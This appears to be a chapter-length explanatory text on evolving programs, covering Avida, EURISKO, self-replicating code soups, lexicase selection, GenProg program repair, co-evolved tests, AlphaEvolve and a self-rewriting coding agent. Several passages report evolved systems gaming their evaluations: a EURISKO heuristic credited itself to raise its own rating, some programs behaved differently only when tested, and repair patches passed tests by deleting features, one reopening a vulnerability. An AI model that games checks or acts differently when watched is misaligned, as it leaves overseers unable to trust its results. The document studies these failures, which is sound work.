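An organism receives the reward for each function only once in its life, and only if all 32 bits of its answer are right. The rewards multiply, so an organism that performs all nine functions gets 2²⁵ (about 33.5 million) times as much processor time as one of the same length that performs none. The basic allowance of processor time is proportional to length, which removes the handicap that longer programs had under Tierra's equal turns.

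Each population started as 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction ancestor. The ancestor used 15 of its instructions to reproduce, and the other 35 were filler. No single mutation could give it even the simplest function. The populations evolved for as long as the ancestor would have taken to go through almost 16,000 generations.

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
| --- | --- | --- |
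| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tried about 21.5 million different programs on average, compared with 12.2 million in the populations with all nine rewards. They tried more because their organisms stayed smaller and reproduced faster.

A simplified calculation shows why intermediate rewards matter. Suppose a function needs four particular changes, each of which occurs in one copy in a thousand. If an organism with only some of them has no advantage and soon dies out, all four must occur in the same copy, which happens about once in a trillion copies. If each change is rewarded and spreads before the next occurs, the population needs about a thousand copies per change, or about four thousand in total.

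In one population that Lenski and colleagues traced in full, the first organism to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. The organism also needed 22 of those 35 for simpler functions. A single mutation produced EQU, but it relied on existing instructions that earlier rewards had helped to preserve.

The mutation just before the one that produced EQU destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that earlier mutation in the first organism with EQU, the organism could no longer perform EQU. In three of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended on a harmful mutation one step earlier. An environment that eliminated every organism that did worse than its parent would have closed off those routes.

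### The price of intermediate rewards

Lenski and colleagues anticipate the complaint that they "stacked the deck" by choosing a function that builds on simpler, useful ones. They reply that evolutionary theory requires this. The reply is fair, since they set out to test that theory, but an engineer who wants a particular program has to guess which intermediate steps lead to it and deliberately make them useful.

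The experiment gives some reason to think the guess can be rough. EQU evolved in at least some populations whichever one or two of the simpler functions went unrewarded, and the overall success rate fell only from 46 to 34 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. But the researchers removed only one, two or all eight of the rewards, so their results don't show how many steps a designer can miss. They also knew the fewest nands each function needs, which gave them a scale of difficulty for setting the rewards. Nobody has such a scale for a program that controls a robot or schedules deliveries.

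The sizes of the rewards can also cause problems. Of the 23 mutations that first produced EQU, 20 destroyed one or more of the simpler functions, and 20 would have been harmful overall if EQU had earned no reward. They succeeded because EQU multiplied an organism's processor time by 32, which was enough to make up for the loss. A mutation that produced EQU but destroyed both NOR and XOR would multiply processor time by 32 and divide it by 256, so selection would probably remove it. A population can therefore get stuck at the intermediate steps that were meant to lead it to the goal.

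Avida's users have applied the same approach to engineering. In *Harnessing Digital Evolution* (2008), Philip McKinley, Betty Cheng and colleagues describe several projects, including work on cooperation among devices in a network. Heather Goldsby and Cheng also had organisms construct state diagrams, charts of how software should react to events. An organism earned processor time if its diagram could carry out scenarios that engineers had supplied and passed automated checks of required properties. In one application, the method generated a range of candidate designs for a network of river sensors that warns of floods. Engineers can read a state diagram much more easily than an evolved genome, which helps them check it. They still had to write the scenarios and properties, and a diagram could satisfy all of them but specify the wrong response to a situation that nobody had listed.

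### Letting customers set the rewards

In Avida, the designer decides how much to reward each task. Three years before Ray's first paper on Tierra, Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Comparative Ecology*, proposed letting programs and their users set prices. In their computational market, each program has money, pays for the processor time and storage it uses, and earns money by selling services to people or other programs. A successful program can buy more processor time and make varied copies of itself, and part of what the copies earn goes back to their creators. Programs that cannot cover their costs run out of money and disappear.

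The system prevents programs from taking each other's money, interfering with each other's data, or using each other's trademarks, and it allows only a mint to issue currency. Miller and Drexler expect these rules to produce a market quite different from a biological ecosystem, where predators take food by force and both sides devote much of their resources to attack and defence. In the market, a program can get what another has only by offering something in exchange. A host could charge other programs for running its copy procedure, which Tierra's parasites did for free.

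Payments between programs only move money around, so what the market selects for depends on who brings money in from outside. Programs will evolve to be good at "meeting the criteria for funds allocation", as Miller and Drexler put it, and those criteria are in effect the problem the system is solving. If the money comes from people buying useful services, their purchases determine fitness, as a score does in other systems.

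A market might also ease the problem of guessing intermediate steps. An investor, whether a person or a program, can support work that earns nothing yet and take a share of later profits. Many investors would then do the guessing, losing money when they are wrong, and the designer would need to pay only for final results. Miller and Drexler, however, offer many of their claims as hypotheses to test by running such markets.

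### Heuristics that rewarded themselves

Their case for strict rules about money draws on EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that contained a population of heuristics, or rules of thumb. Some dealt with a subject such as war games or chip design, and others created and judged heuristics. Each had a rating for how interesting it was, and those with higher ratings got more processor time.

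During one run, a heuristic reached the highest possible rating by listing itself as a creator of whatever heuristics the system judged interesting. The system then judged it interesting too, because it had apparently helped create so many interesting heuristics. This was an exploit in the sense used above. Lenat also reported that EURISKO regularly found ways to enter infinite loops during long runs.

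Lenat limited the problem by tuning the judging heuristics by hand and protecting some of them from change. Miller and Drexler object that this works only if every heuristic that can assign ratings is protected, which would stop a large part of the system from adapting. Banning heuristics from rating themselves would not be enough either, because they could evolve to reward each other. A heuristic that regularly gets high ratings from a particular judge benefits from giving that judge some of its processor time, because this increases the judge's influence.

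EURISKO's judges could create value from nothing. Miller and Drexler would replace the ratings with a currency that no participant can create. Suppose three heuristics do nothing but pay one another for worthless advice. They start with 30 units between them, and each spends one unit per round on processor time. Their payments to one another don't change the group's total, so it loses three units per round and runs out after ten rounds unless someone outside pays it. This method works without anyone recognising the conspiracy or knowing how many heuristics are in it, which makes it more robust than Lenat's tuning.

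Conservation of money prevents programs from creating money to pay themselves, but it doesn't stop buyers from paying for the wrong thing, because payment depends on what they can perceive. Miller and Drexler discuss part of this problem as fraud, and think no simple rule could eliminate it, since the system would have to understand every promise a program might make. They expect buyers to become wary and rely on trademarks and reputation agencies, so that honest and productive sellers win in the end.

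How well this works depends on how often buyers notice defects. Suppose a service sells for 5 units, a proper version costs 3 to provide and a shoddy one costs 1, and buyers refuse to pay for results they notice are bad. The honest seller makes 2 units per sale. If buyers notice a fraction p of shoddy results, the shoddy seller makes 5(1 − p) − 1 on average, which is more than 2 whenever p is below 40 percent. A reputation system lowers that threshold, because a seller who is caught also loses later customers. If nobody ever notices the defect, a reputation system makes no difference. The shoddy seller then makes 4 units per sale, and the market selects for the defect.

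Checking also takes considerable resources, as Miller and Drexler acknowledge, and people often buy software because they cannot do the work themselves. A market therefore seems best suited to services whose results are easy to check, which are also the services a designer could most easily write a scoring rule for.

### Copying that nobody wrote

Tierra and Avida both start with a hand-written ancestor that can reproduce. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started instead with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes and treated each as a program. Their main experiments used a minimal language, adapted for the purpose, in which only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions.

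In each round, the computer picks random pairs of strings, joins each pair end to end, runs the result for a limited time and splits it back into two. The instructions can write to the memory that holds the code, so a program can alter itself or its partner. The system does not score programs and has no built-in operation for copying them.

Stable self-copying programs appeared within 16,000 rounds in 40 percent of 1,000 runs. Such a program overwrites its partner with a copy of itself, and both copies can then do the same to other programs. The researchers detected these takeovers by compressing the whole memory, since thousands of copies of one string compress far better than random bytes. In most of the set-ups they explored, self-copying programs arose mainly because programs modified one another, and they could arise even without random mutation.

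Whether self-copying programs emerge depends on the language. The researchers also saw them emerge in several other languages, including the instruction set of the Z80, a real processor. They have seen none so far in SUBLEQ, an even more minimal language. Self-copying programs are possible in SUBLEQ, but the shortest ones written by hand are much longer than in the other languages. The other results suggest that if programs can write over one another, the environment may select for copying whether or not its designers intended it to.

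Like Tierra, these soups reward programs only for copying themselves. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) added a task. They started with 524,288 random Z80 programs of 32 bytes, divided among 32 grids, and gave each grid a polynomial to compute. Before a program can interact with a partner, the system tests it on three inputs. A program that gets all three right can interact with a probability of up to 1, and one that fails can interact with a probability of 0.3. A correct answer in Avida speeds up a copying process that the organism already has, whereas here it only brings more opportunities to interact. A program that computes correctly but cannot copy itself will therefore soon be overwritten.

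Self-copying and problem-solving still evolved together, but the number of solved tasks fell as the first successful copiers spread, because they filled all 32 bytes with copying instructions and had no room for anything else. The number recovered when a compact copier took over, which used a single block-copy instruction and needed only a few bytes. This copier also tolerates mutations better and replaced the earlier one even in runs without tasks, but the tasks sped up the replacement considerably, because a program with free space can also earn the reward for solving them.

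When the researchers reduced the reward according to how many steps a program took during the test, programs evolved to halt as soon as they had the answer. In a minority of runs, they halted only during the test. The system puts the test's input in a register that holds zero during ordinary interactions, and some programs evolved to halt if that register was not zero. Ofria had likewise found that organisms in Avida could evolve to behave differently in a test environment.

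For a designer, the most useful result is that solving simpler tasks helped programs solve harder ones. Normally, 5 percent of interactions draw the partner from the whole population, so code can occasionally move between grids that have different tasks. Without this exchange, no grid solved anything harder than a first-order polynomial. Cicala and colleagues also tried devoting the entire population to one task at a time. This gave each task 32 times as many programs, but these runs solved at most 15 of the simplest tasks. Giving partial credit for answers that were numerically close to correct made no significant difference. A nearly correct answer is apparently weak evidence that a program is the right kind, whereas a program that solves a simpler polynomial contains parts that can be reused to solve a harder one.

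The researchers then tried teaching the tasks in sequence. Ordering them from easier to harder, the obvious choice, worked markedly worse on quadratic and cubic polynomials than following the order in which solutions had evolved from one another in the linked grids. A designer who uses linked grids doesn't have to choose the order, but still has to supply the tasks, and here all 32 were polynomials.

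Requiring programs to evolve their own copying also had a drawback. When copying was built into the system, with the same tasks and the same exchange between grids, the population solved more of the harder polynomials, because programs could use all 32 bytes for computing and passed them on intact. Evolved copying led to each solution by a wider variety of routes, but that variety did not help the population solve more tasks. Based on this comparison, building copying into the environment is the better choice for someone who wants useful programs.

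## Scoring programs by the tests they pass

When the environment copies the programs, the designer only has to score them on the task. *Genetic programming*, the method behind the run on x² + x + 1, usually does this by adding up each program's errors over a set of tests, which in that run were the four rows of the table. The sum can hide what a program is good at. As with the program that returned 45, even a perfect total doesn't guarantee correct results on inputs that the tests leave out.

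### Trees and instruction lists

Random cutting and splicing would ruin most ordinary code, so genetic programming stores programs in forms that tolerate it, such as trees. As a tree, the program x·x + 1 has a plus sign at the top and two branches below it. One branch is a multiplication sign with an x on each side, and the other is the number 1. Crossover replaces a random branch with one from the other parent, and mutation replaces a random branch with a newly made one.

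The result is always a formula the computer can evaluate, as long as every operation accepts any number. Ordinary division fails at zero, so Geiger, Briesch and colleagues (2025), in *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed*, replaced it with a similar operation that always works. They evolved populations of 500 trees for 2,000 generations to fit formulas to data, and capped the trees at 17 levels because evolved trees tend to grow.

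The other common form is a list of instructions. In Push, a language designed for evolution, x·x + 1 could be written as the list x, x, multiply, 1, add. If the input is 3, the computer puts 3 on a stack twice, replaces both copies with their product, 9, puts 1 on top, and replaces the 9 and the 1 with their sum, 10. Push has a separate stack for each type of data, so an instruction that adds numbers never picks up a piece of text. If there are too few arguments for an instruction, it does nothing. Almost any list of instructions therefore runs.

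The way to measure a program's error depends on the type of output. *General Program Synthesis Benchmark Suite* (Helmuth and Spector, 2015) uses the difference from the correct answer for numbers, the number of single-character edits needed to correct the output (edit distance) for text, and 0 or 1 for yes-or-no answers. The choice of measure can decide whether a run succeeds. In one problem, programs had to print a text with a set number of words per line. Helmuth and Spector found no solutions using edit distance alone, but found some after adding separate errors for line breaks and word counts.

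### What a sum throws away

Suppose the task is to return the absolute value of x, so that −6 becomes 6 and 7 stays 7. The language has an instruction that checks whether a number is negative, and the population has four programs.

| Program | Error at −6 | Error at −2 | Error at 3 | Error at 7 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: x | 12 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| B: −x | 0 | 0 | 6 | 14 | 20 |
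| C: 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| D: 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 |

A is right for every positive number and B for every negative one, so "if x is negative, run B, otherwise run A" solves the task. C ignores its input but has the lowest total. In tournaments of two, C becomes the parent half the time and B never does. Selecting on the sum therefore favours C, which has no part of the solution, over B, which has half of it.

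Weak programs are less likely to win larger tournaments. A program from the worse half of a large population can win a tournament of seven only if all seven programs drawn come from that half. The chance of this is 1 in 2⁷, or less than 1 percent.

### Lexicase selection

*Lexicase selection* never adds up the errors. Each time the computer needs a parent, it does the following:

1. It makes the whole population candidates and shuffles the tests into a random order.
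2. It keeps only the candidates with the lowest error on the first test.
3. If one candidate is left, that candidate becomes the parent.
4. Otherwise the computer repeats step 2 with the next test. If the tests run out, it picks one of the remaining candidates at random.

In the example, if the shuffle puts 3 or 7 first, A is the only program with no error and becomes the parent at once. If −6 comes first, B becomes the parent at once. If −2 comes first, B and D both have no error, so the choice depends on the next test. B becomes the parent if that test is −6, and D does if it is 3 or 7.

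| Program | Chance of becoming the parent, tournament of two | Chance, lexicase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: x | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| B: −x | 0 | 1/3 |
| C: 4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| D: 2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

C is never the parent, because it does not do best on any test. Keeping only the best candidates on each test causes trouble when errors are decimals, since a program that is off by 0.0010 is eliminated by one that is off by 0.0009. A variant called *epsilon-lexicase* therefore keeps every candidate within a small margin of the best.

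In one run with lexicase selection, 45 different programs solved the problem in the same generation, and all of them had the same parent. That parent and its own parent were in the worst quarter of their generations by total error. In *Lexicase Selection of Specialists*, Helmuth, Pantridge and Spector (2019) tested whether such *specialists*, which do very well on some tests and badly on others, explain why the method works. Over eight problems, lexicase selection took 7.9 percent of its parents from the worse half of the population, compared with 3.3 percent for tournaments of seven. Ties in total error raised the tournament figure above the theoretical 0.8 percent. When the researchers removed the programs with the worst totals before each round of selection, lexicase selection solved fewer problems and the population became less diverse. The specialists therefore seem to matter, though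 they are a small minority of the parents.

### How well it works

Helmuth and Spector's benchmark has 29 problems from introductory programming courses. They ran each selection method 100 times on each problem, with 1,000 programs per generation and up to 300 generations. A run counted as a success only if it produced a program that passed every test used for selection and every test in a separate set, usually of 1,000 or more. The table gives the number of successes on nine of the problems.

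| Problem | Tournaments of seven | Lexicase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add a whole number and a decimal | 68 | 98 |
| Find the smallest of four numbers | 75 | 81 |
| Replace spaces with line breaks and count the other characters | 8 | 51 |
| Print the lengths of several texts in reverse order | 7 | 66 |
| Average a list of numbers | 14 | 16 |
| Find the median of three numbers | 7 | 45 |
| Count the odd numbers in a list | 0 | 8 |
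| Turn a mark into a letter grade | 0 | 4 |
| Translate a text into pig Latin | 0 | 0 |

Lexicase selection solved 22 of the 29 problems at least once, and tournament selection solved 13. These are beginners' exercises, and each run could try up to 300,000 programs, so the results are modest by the standards of human programmers.

In *Benchmarking Parent Selection for Program Synthesis by Genetic Programming*, Helmuth and Abdelhady (2020) later ranked 21 selection methods on problems from the same suite. Plain lexicase had an average rank of 6.2 and tournament selection 15.2. The best method, at 2.2, was lexicase with *down-sampling*, which scores each generation on a small random subset of the tests and uses the time saved to run more generations.

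The ranking did not include tournament selection with down-sampling. Geiger and colleagues tried that combination on formula-fitting problems, using a random tenth of the tests in each generation. It did about as well as epsilon-lexicase and ran considerably faster. It also usually matched or beat tournament selection that used all the tests, with a tenth as many evaluations. These results don't show that down-sampled tournaments would catch up on programming problems. Specialists are probably more valuable there, because most of the benchmark's problems need a program that is right every time, whereas a nearly right formula is still useful.

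Neither method prevents programs from fitting only the tests used for selection. On one of Helmuth and Spector's problems, lexicase produced 14 programs that passed all of those tests, and all 14 failed on new ones. On five other problems, 20 or more runs ended this way. This was especially common on problems with yes-or-no answers, probably because a wrong rule can often give the right answer by chance.

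### Repairing software with tests as the specification

Automated program repair applied the same idea to real software. GenProg, the best-known early system, takes a faulty program, some tests it fails and some it passes. It then evolves patches, which are sets of edits to the program:

1. It finds the statements that run during the failing tests, since the fault is probably among them.
2. It creates a population of random patches that delete some of these statements or insert code copied from elsewhere in the same program. The assumption is that a programmer who made a mistake in one place probably wrote similar code correctly in another.
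3. It applies each patch, runs the tests, and computes a score from a weighted count of the tests passed.
4. It selects, recombines and mutates patches until one passes every test or time runs out, and then strips out unnecessary edits.

*A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, 2012) reported that GenProg fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs for about $8 each.

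Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the patches. For 37 of the 55 bugs, no patch gave correct outputs even on the tests GenProg had used. Many of the test scripts had checked only that the program exited without reporting an error. For the other 18 bugs at least one patch did pass, but only 2 bugs had a correct patch. (By the researchers' count, 36 of the 105 bugs were really deliberate changes to what the software did.)

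Of the 110 patches that did pass, 104 amounted to deleting code or making a function stop early. Typically, only one test used a buggy feature, so disabling the feature made that test pass without causing others to fail. One patch removed a faulty safety check from an image library, which brought back a vulnerability that let remote attackers run their own code. Qi and colleagues also built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It produced passing patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct ones for 3, so GenProg's evolutionary search had gained nothing over simple deletion.

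They then reran GenProg with repaired scripts and extra tests that exposed the bad patches. It found 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all of them wrong. After they added tests against those, it found none. One explanation is that GenProg could not express most of the correct patches. A later system, SPR, could express correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg could express only 3 of those patches. Another explanation is that the score gave evolution little guidance. Most of the bugs came with a single failing test, so the unpatched program already passed all the others, and a patch halfway to a solution scored no better than one that did nothing. Avida's populations had failed in a similar way when only EQU was rewarded.

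### What held-out tests found

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease*, Smith, Barr and colleagues measured the problem on a larger set of bugs in very small programs. They collected 998 faulty solutions to six homework assignments from a beginners' programming course. Each assignment had two independent sets of tests, one written by the instructor and one generated by software from a correct solution. The researchers gave GenProg the instructor's tests and held out the generated ones to judge its patches.

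GenProg produced a patch for 60 percent of the 778 programs that failed at least one of the instructor's tests. Every patch passed all the tests GenProg had used, but the median patch passed 75 percent of the held-out tests. If a program had passed most of its tests before the repair, the patch was at least as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them. Patches were better when GenProg had more of the instructor's tests, and much worse when the researchers swapped the two sets and guided the repair with the generated tests.

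Claire Le Goues, who led the 2012 study, is also an author of this one, which includes some arguments in GenProg's defence. Methods that need a formal specification cannot repair most existing software, because it doesn't have one. In March 2014, only 43 of the 4,685 Python-related packages in the main collection of Debian, a version of Linux, used the most popular tool for writing such specifications. Most projects do have tests. The students' own fixes also overfitted to the instructor's tests, and GenProg did no worse than the students.

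The comparison with students is weaker than it looks, because few people would let a beginner patch a web server unsupervised. Qi and colleagues also point out that a human developer understands what the program is for and wants to fix it, so a limited set of tests can be enough for a person but not for an automatic search. As evidence for using more than tests, they cite Prophet, a system that learned the features of successful patches written by people. It produced correct patches for 14 of the 105 bugs, seven times as many as GenProg.

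*Patch Quality and Diversity of Invariant-Guided Search-Based Program Repair* (2020) notes that other studies had found a high proportion of incorrect patches from a range of repair methods, not just GenProg. One response has been to filter patches after the search. *Astor* (2018) describes a filter that ran patched programs on many automatically varied inputs and rejected 321 of 427 overfitted patches. Another filter blocked 56 percent of incorrect patches without losing any correct ones. A developer still has to read the patches that get through.

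Language models can now write the candidate patches, and tests are still the standard way to judge them. The criticism has become mainstream in the field. In June 2025, ISSTA, the software-testing conference that had published the paper by Qi and colleagues, had them give a plenary talk on it as one of the conference's most influential papers.

### How far held-out tests can be trusted

A program that gives wrong answers on a share f of all inputs passes n randomly drawn tests with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. A program that is wrong on one input in ten has a 43 percent chance of passing eight tests, about as many as the homework assignments had, and practically no chance of passing a thousand. A program that is wrong on one input in a thousand still has a 37 percent chance of passing a thousand tests. Held-out tests therefore catch common errors but often miss rare ones, and an attacker may need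 only one input that triggers a rare error.

Held-out tests also lose their value with use. Suppose a designer repeats a run 200 times, and each run ends in a flawed program that has a 1 percent chance of passing the held-out tests by luck. On average, two of these programs will pass. A designer who keeps whatever passes has used the held-out tests for selection and needs new tests to judge the result. Adding failed held-out tests to the score, as Qi and colleagues did when they reran GenProg, also uses them for selection. Someone therefore has to keep inventing tests that the current programs fail.

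### Evolving the tests

In *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) left this job to evolution. His programs were *sorting networks*, fixed sequences of comparators. A comparator compares the values at two positions in a list and swaps them if the larger comes first. To sort three numbers, a network can compare positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again.

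A network that sorts every list of zeros and ones will sort any list of numbers. Proving that a 16-position network works therefore takes 65,536 tests instead of about 21 trillion, one for every possible order. Mathematicians had reduced the 16-position network from 65 comparators in 1962 to 60 in 1969.

Hillis first evolved sorting networks without evolving the tests. Each network had between 60 and 120 comparators. The first 32 were the ones that open most of the best known designs, and the rest were random. He scored each network by the share of a random sample of lists it sorted, and bred the better half of the population. With 65,536 networks and up to 5,000 generations, the shortest working network had 65 comparators.

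He found two causes for the lack of progress. Populations got stuck on decent networks that could be improved only by first making them worse, and most of the tests had become so easy that they no longer distinguished one network from another. The three-position network shows the second problem. Without its last comparator, it sorts seven of the eight lists of zeros and ones and fails only on 1 1 0. A sample of two different lists misses this flaw three times out of four.

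In the second version, a population of "parasites" evolved alongside the networks. Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 test lists, scored by how many of them the network at the same place on a grid failed to sort. If a flawed network became common, tests that exposed the flaw multiplied, and the network lost its advantage. The surviving tests were hard, so each network needed only a few, which also saved time. The best network from these runs had 61 comparators, one more than the record.

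Hillis writes that runs with parasites were consistently better and faster, but he gives only the best result for each method and does not say how many runs he made. The size of the improvement is therefore uncertain. Also, more than half of the 61 comparators came from the human designs he started with.

Sorting suits this method because anyone can work out the right answer to a new test by sorting the list. In program repair, however, a computer can easily generate inputs on which a patched program behaves differently from the original, but without a specification it cannot determine whether the difference is a fix or a new bug.

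### When co-evolution stalls

Two populations can keep adapting to each other without either getting better. Suppose networks for three positions are limited to two comparators. Network P compares positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, and fails only on 1 1 0. Network Q makes the same comparisons in the reverse order and fails only on 1 0 0. If most networks are P, the test 1 1 0 multiplies. Q passes it, so Q takes over, and then the test 1 0 0 multiplies and brings back P. Each population gains on its current opponents, but every network still fails one of the eight possible lists of 0s and 1s.

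This is called *cycling*, and a common remedy is to keep an archive of past opponents, often called a hall of fame. If the evaluator keeps both tests, P and Q each pass one of them and neither has an advantage. If the designer then allows a third comparator, a network that passes both will spread. Testing against the whole archive takes more computation as it grows, so designers usually test against a sample. Hillis regarded the constant turnover as useful because it stopped populations from settling on a mediocre network. Turnover can reflect either progress or cycling, and designers can tell which only by using a fixed set of tests outside the contest.

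Co-evolution also stalls if one side becomes too strong. If every parasite's tests defeat every network completely, all the networks score zero and the computer chooses parents at random, even if some networks are close to working. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) addresses this failure, known as *disengagement*, by making parasites less virulent. A parasite gets the highest score for defeating only some of its opponents, rather than all of them.

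One rule of this kind gives a parasite that defeats a share x of its opponents a score of

2x/v − (x/v)²

which is highest when x equals v. If v is 1, the most destructive parasite scores highest, as usual. If v is 0.75, a parasite that defeats every network scores 0.89, the same as one that defeats half of them, and one that defeats three quarters scores 1. Selection then favours tests that some networks pass and others fail, which are the tests that help the computer choose between networks. *Learning lessons from the common cold* reports benefits from reduced virulence in a simple model, and its results on sorting networks suggest that it can help with practical problems too. The designer still has to choose v, and if it is too low, the parasites evolve towards tests that almost every network passes.

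## Evolving programs with language models

Genetic programming and GenProg change programs at random, with no information about what a change will do. A language model can read the program, its scores and the task description, and write a change that looks likely to help.

Program B from the first example, x·x + 1, returns 1, 2, 5 and 10 where the table has 1, 3, 7 and 13, so it falls short by 0, 1, 2 and 3. These shortfalls equal x, so anyone who sees them can fix the program by adding x. The evaluator in that run passed on only their sum, 6, and the computer found the fix by a lucky crossover. A language model given all four outputs could probably correct the program in a single edit.

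This affects the second term of the Price equation, the average difference between children and their parents, which random mutation usually makes negative. A model that edits well makes it less negative, or even positive. But each variant takes far more computation to produce. Flipping a bit takes almost none, whereas a language model may process tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments in which it reads and writes text) to produce one new program.

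### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

The best-known early system of this kind is FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023. It found new mathematical constructions and a new rule for packing items into bins. Its successor is AlphaEvolve. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare the two:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What evolves | One Python function of 10 to 20 lines | Whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
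| Samples from the language model | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to evaluate a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors at once |
| Effect of a larger model | None | Better results |

A user of AlphaEvolve supplies a starting program, with the parts that may change marked, and an evaluation function that returns one or more scores. The starting program can be crude, as long as it runs. The following steps show one cycle, using an example in which the task is to improve a program that trains an image classifier.

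1. The program database supplies a parent and a few other past programs as inspiration. It holds several partly separate populations, called islands, and it keeps the best program of each of several kinds, so that one successful lineage doesn't crowd out everything else.
2. The system assembles a prompt from the parent's code, the other programs, their scores and some instructions. In the illustration, the parent's classifier gets 86.2 percent of images right and an earlier program's gets 79.6 percent.
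3. A language model replies with edits. Each edit quotes a passage of the parent exactly and gives its replacement. Here the model adds layers to the classifier and switches to a different training method. AlphaEvolve used two Gemini models, a fast one for most suggestions and a more capable one for occasional better ones.
4. Evaluators run the child in stages. It starts with small or easy tests and reaches the expensive ones only if it does well enough on those.
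5. The database stores the child with its scores and output, and it may later become a parent itself.

Many cycles run at the same time, so there are no distinct generations.

Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* recommends three stages for the evaluator. The first checks the code without running its main logic and applies a huge flat penalty for any failure. The second runs functional tests and gives partial credit for the share that pass. Only correct programs reach the third, which measures what the user wants to improve, such as speed. The evaluator also returns error messages for use in later prompts. GenProg did not use error messages, and its score rarely gave credit for a partial repair.

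Users can also evolve programs that search for solutions, instead of evolving the solutions directly. Novikov and colleagues did this for many of the mathematical problems. Each search program received the best construction so far and a fixed time, for example 1,000 seconds, to improve on it. Early in a run, selection favored searches that made large gains from a poor start, and later it favored searches that were good at fine-tuning. The final construction often came from several different search programs used in sequence.

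### AlphaEvolve's results

The results rest on different kinds of evidence.

| Result | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| A method that multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49 | Proof, by exact arithmetic |
| An arrangement of 593 spheres that all touch a central one in 11 dimensions, where the record was 592 | Proof, by checking the arrangement |
| A scheduling rule that recovers 0.7 percent of the computing capacity of Google's data centers | Measurement in production |
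| A 23 percent speed-up of a routine used to train Gemini, which cut training time by 1 percent | Timing on Google's chips, with half of the input sizes held out; now in production |
| A 32 percent speed-up of an attention routine used to run language models | Benchmark, plus an expert check that the code is correct |
| A simpler arithmetic circuit for a Google chip | Formal checks, but other design software found the same simplification |

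Strassen's method of 1969, applied twice, multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications. Methods with fewer than 49 already existed, as Novikov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, but they can't be applied recursively, with each entry of the matrix treated as a smaller matrix. The new method uses 48 and can be applied recursively, so the reduction grows with each level. With five levels, it multiplies 1,024 × 1,024 matrices using (48/49)⁵, or about 90 percent, of the multiplications Strassen's method needs. To rule out rounding errors, the evaluator rounded every number in a candidate method to the nearest whole or half number before checking it.

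Across more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75 percent of cases and beat it in about 20 percent. Some of the gains were tiny, such as one bound that fell from 0.380926 to 0.380924. A construction proves that a result is achievable but doesn't rule out a better one.

The scheduling rule is short enough to work through. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

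−(c + m + c/m + m/c)

and the scheduler sends the job to the machine with the highest score. The last two terms penalize imbalance, because c/m + m/c is smallest when c equals m. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 8 processors and 16 gigabytes free has c = m = 0.25 and scores −2.5. A machine with 4 processors and 32 gigabytes free has c = 0.5 and m = 0.125, and scores about −4.9. The rule picks the first machine. On the second, the job would have left 28 gigabytes of memory with only 2 processors to use it. Google tested the rule on recent workloads that evolution had not used, then introduced it everywhere. The rule only ranks machines that the scheduler has already found able to run the job, so a bad ranking wastes capacity but cannot send a job to an unsuitable machine.

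Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists many further successes, including a 20 percent cut in the excess data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage, and a rise from 14 to over 88 percent in how often a neural network finds workable solutions to a power-grid problem. These are the company's own figures, and the post gives few details about the measurements. There is some outside evidence that the method works without Google's models and code. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that an open-source system of the same type matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems.

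### A coding agent that rewrites itself

A coding agent is a language model together with the code that gives it tools and instructions for reading, writing and running software. A coding agent can edit its own code in the same way. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) builds an evolutionary system on this idea. The name refers to a theoretical machine proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

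The run starts with one simple agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and replacing whole files. In each of 80 rounds:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of all working agents so far. An agent's chance rises with its benchmark score and falls with the number of children it already has, but never reaches zero.
2. The parent's language model examines logs of the parent's attempts at the benchmark and proposes one new feature.
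3. The parent implements the feature in a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. Any child that solves over 40 percent of these 60 and ranks in the archive's top two attempts another 140.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. The system discards it otherwise.

The code around the language model evolves, while the model itself and the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive stay fixed. Useful changes included viewing files by line, replacing a passage without rewriting the whole file, and making several attempts at a task and then having a model choose the best.

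The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python projects with tests that check each solution. The best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks, up from 20 percent for the first agent. A separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. One run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks.

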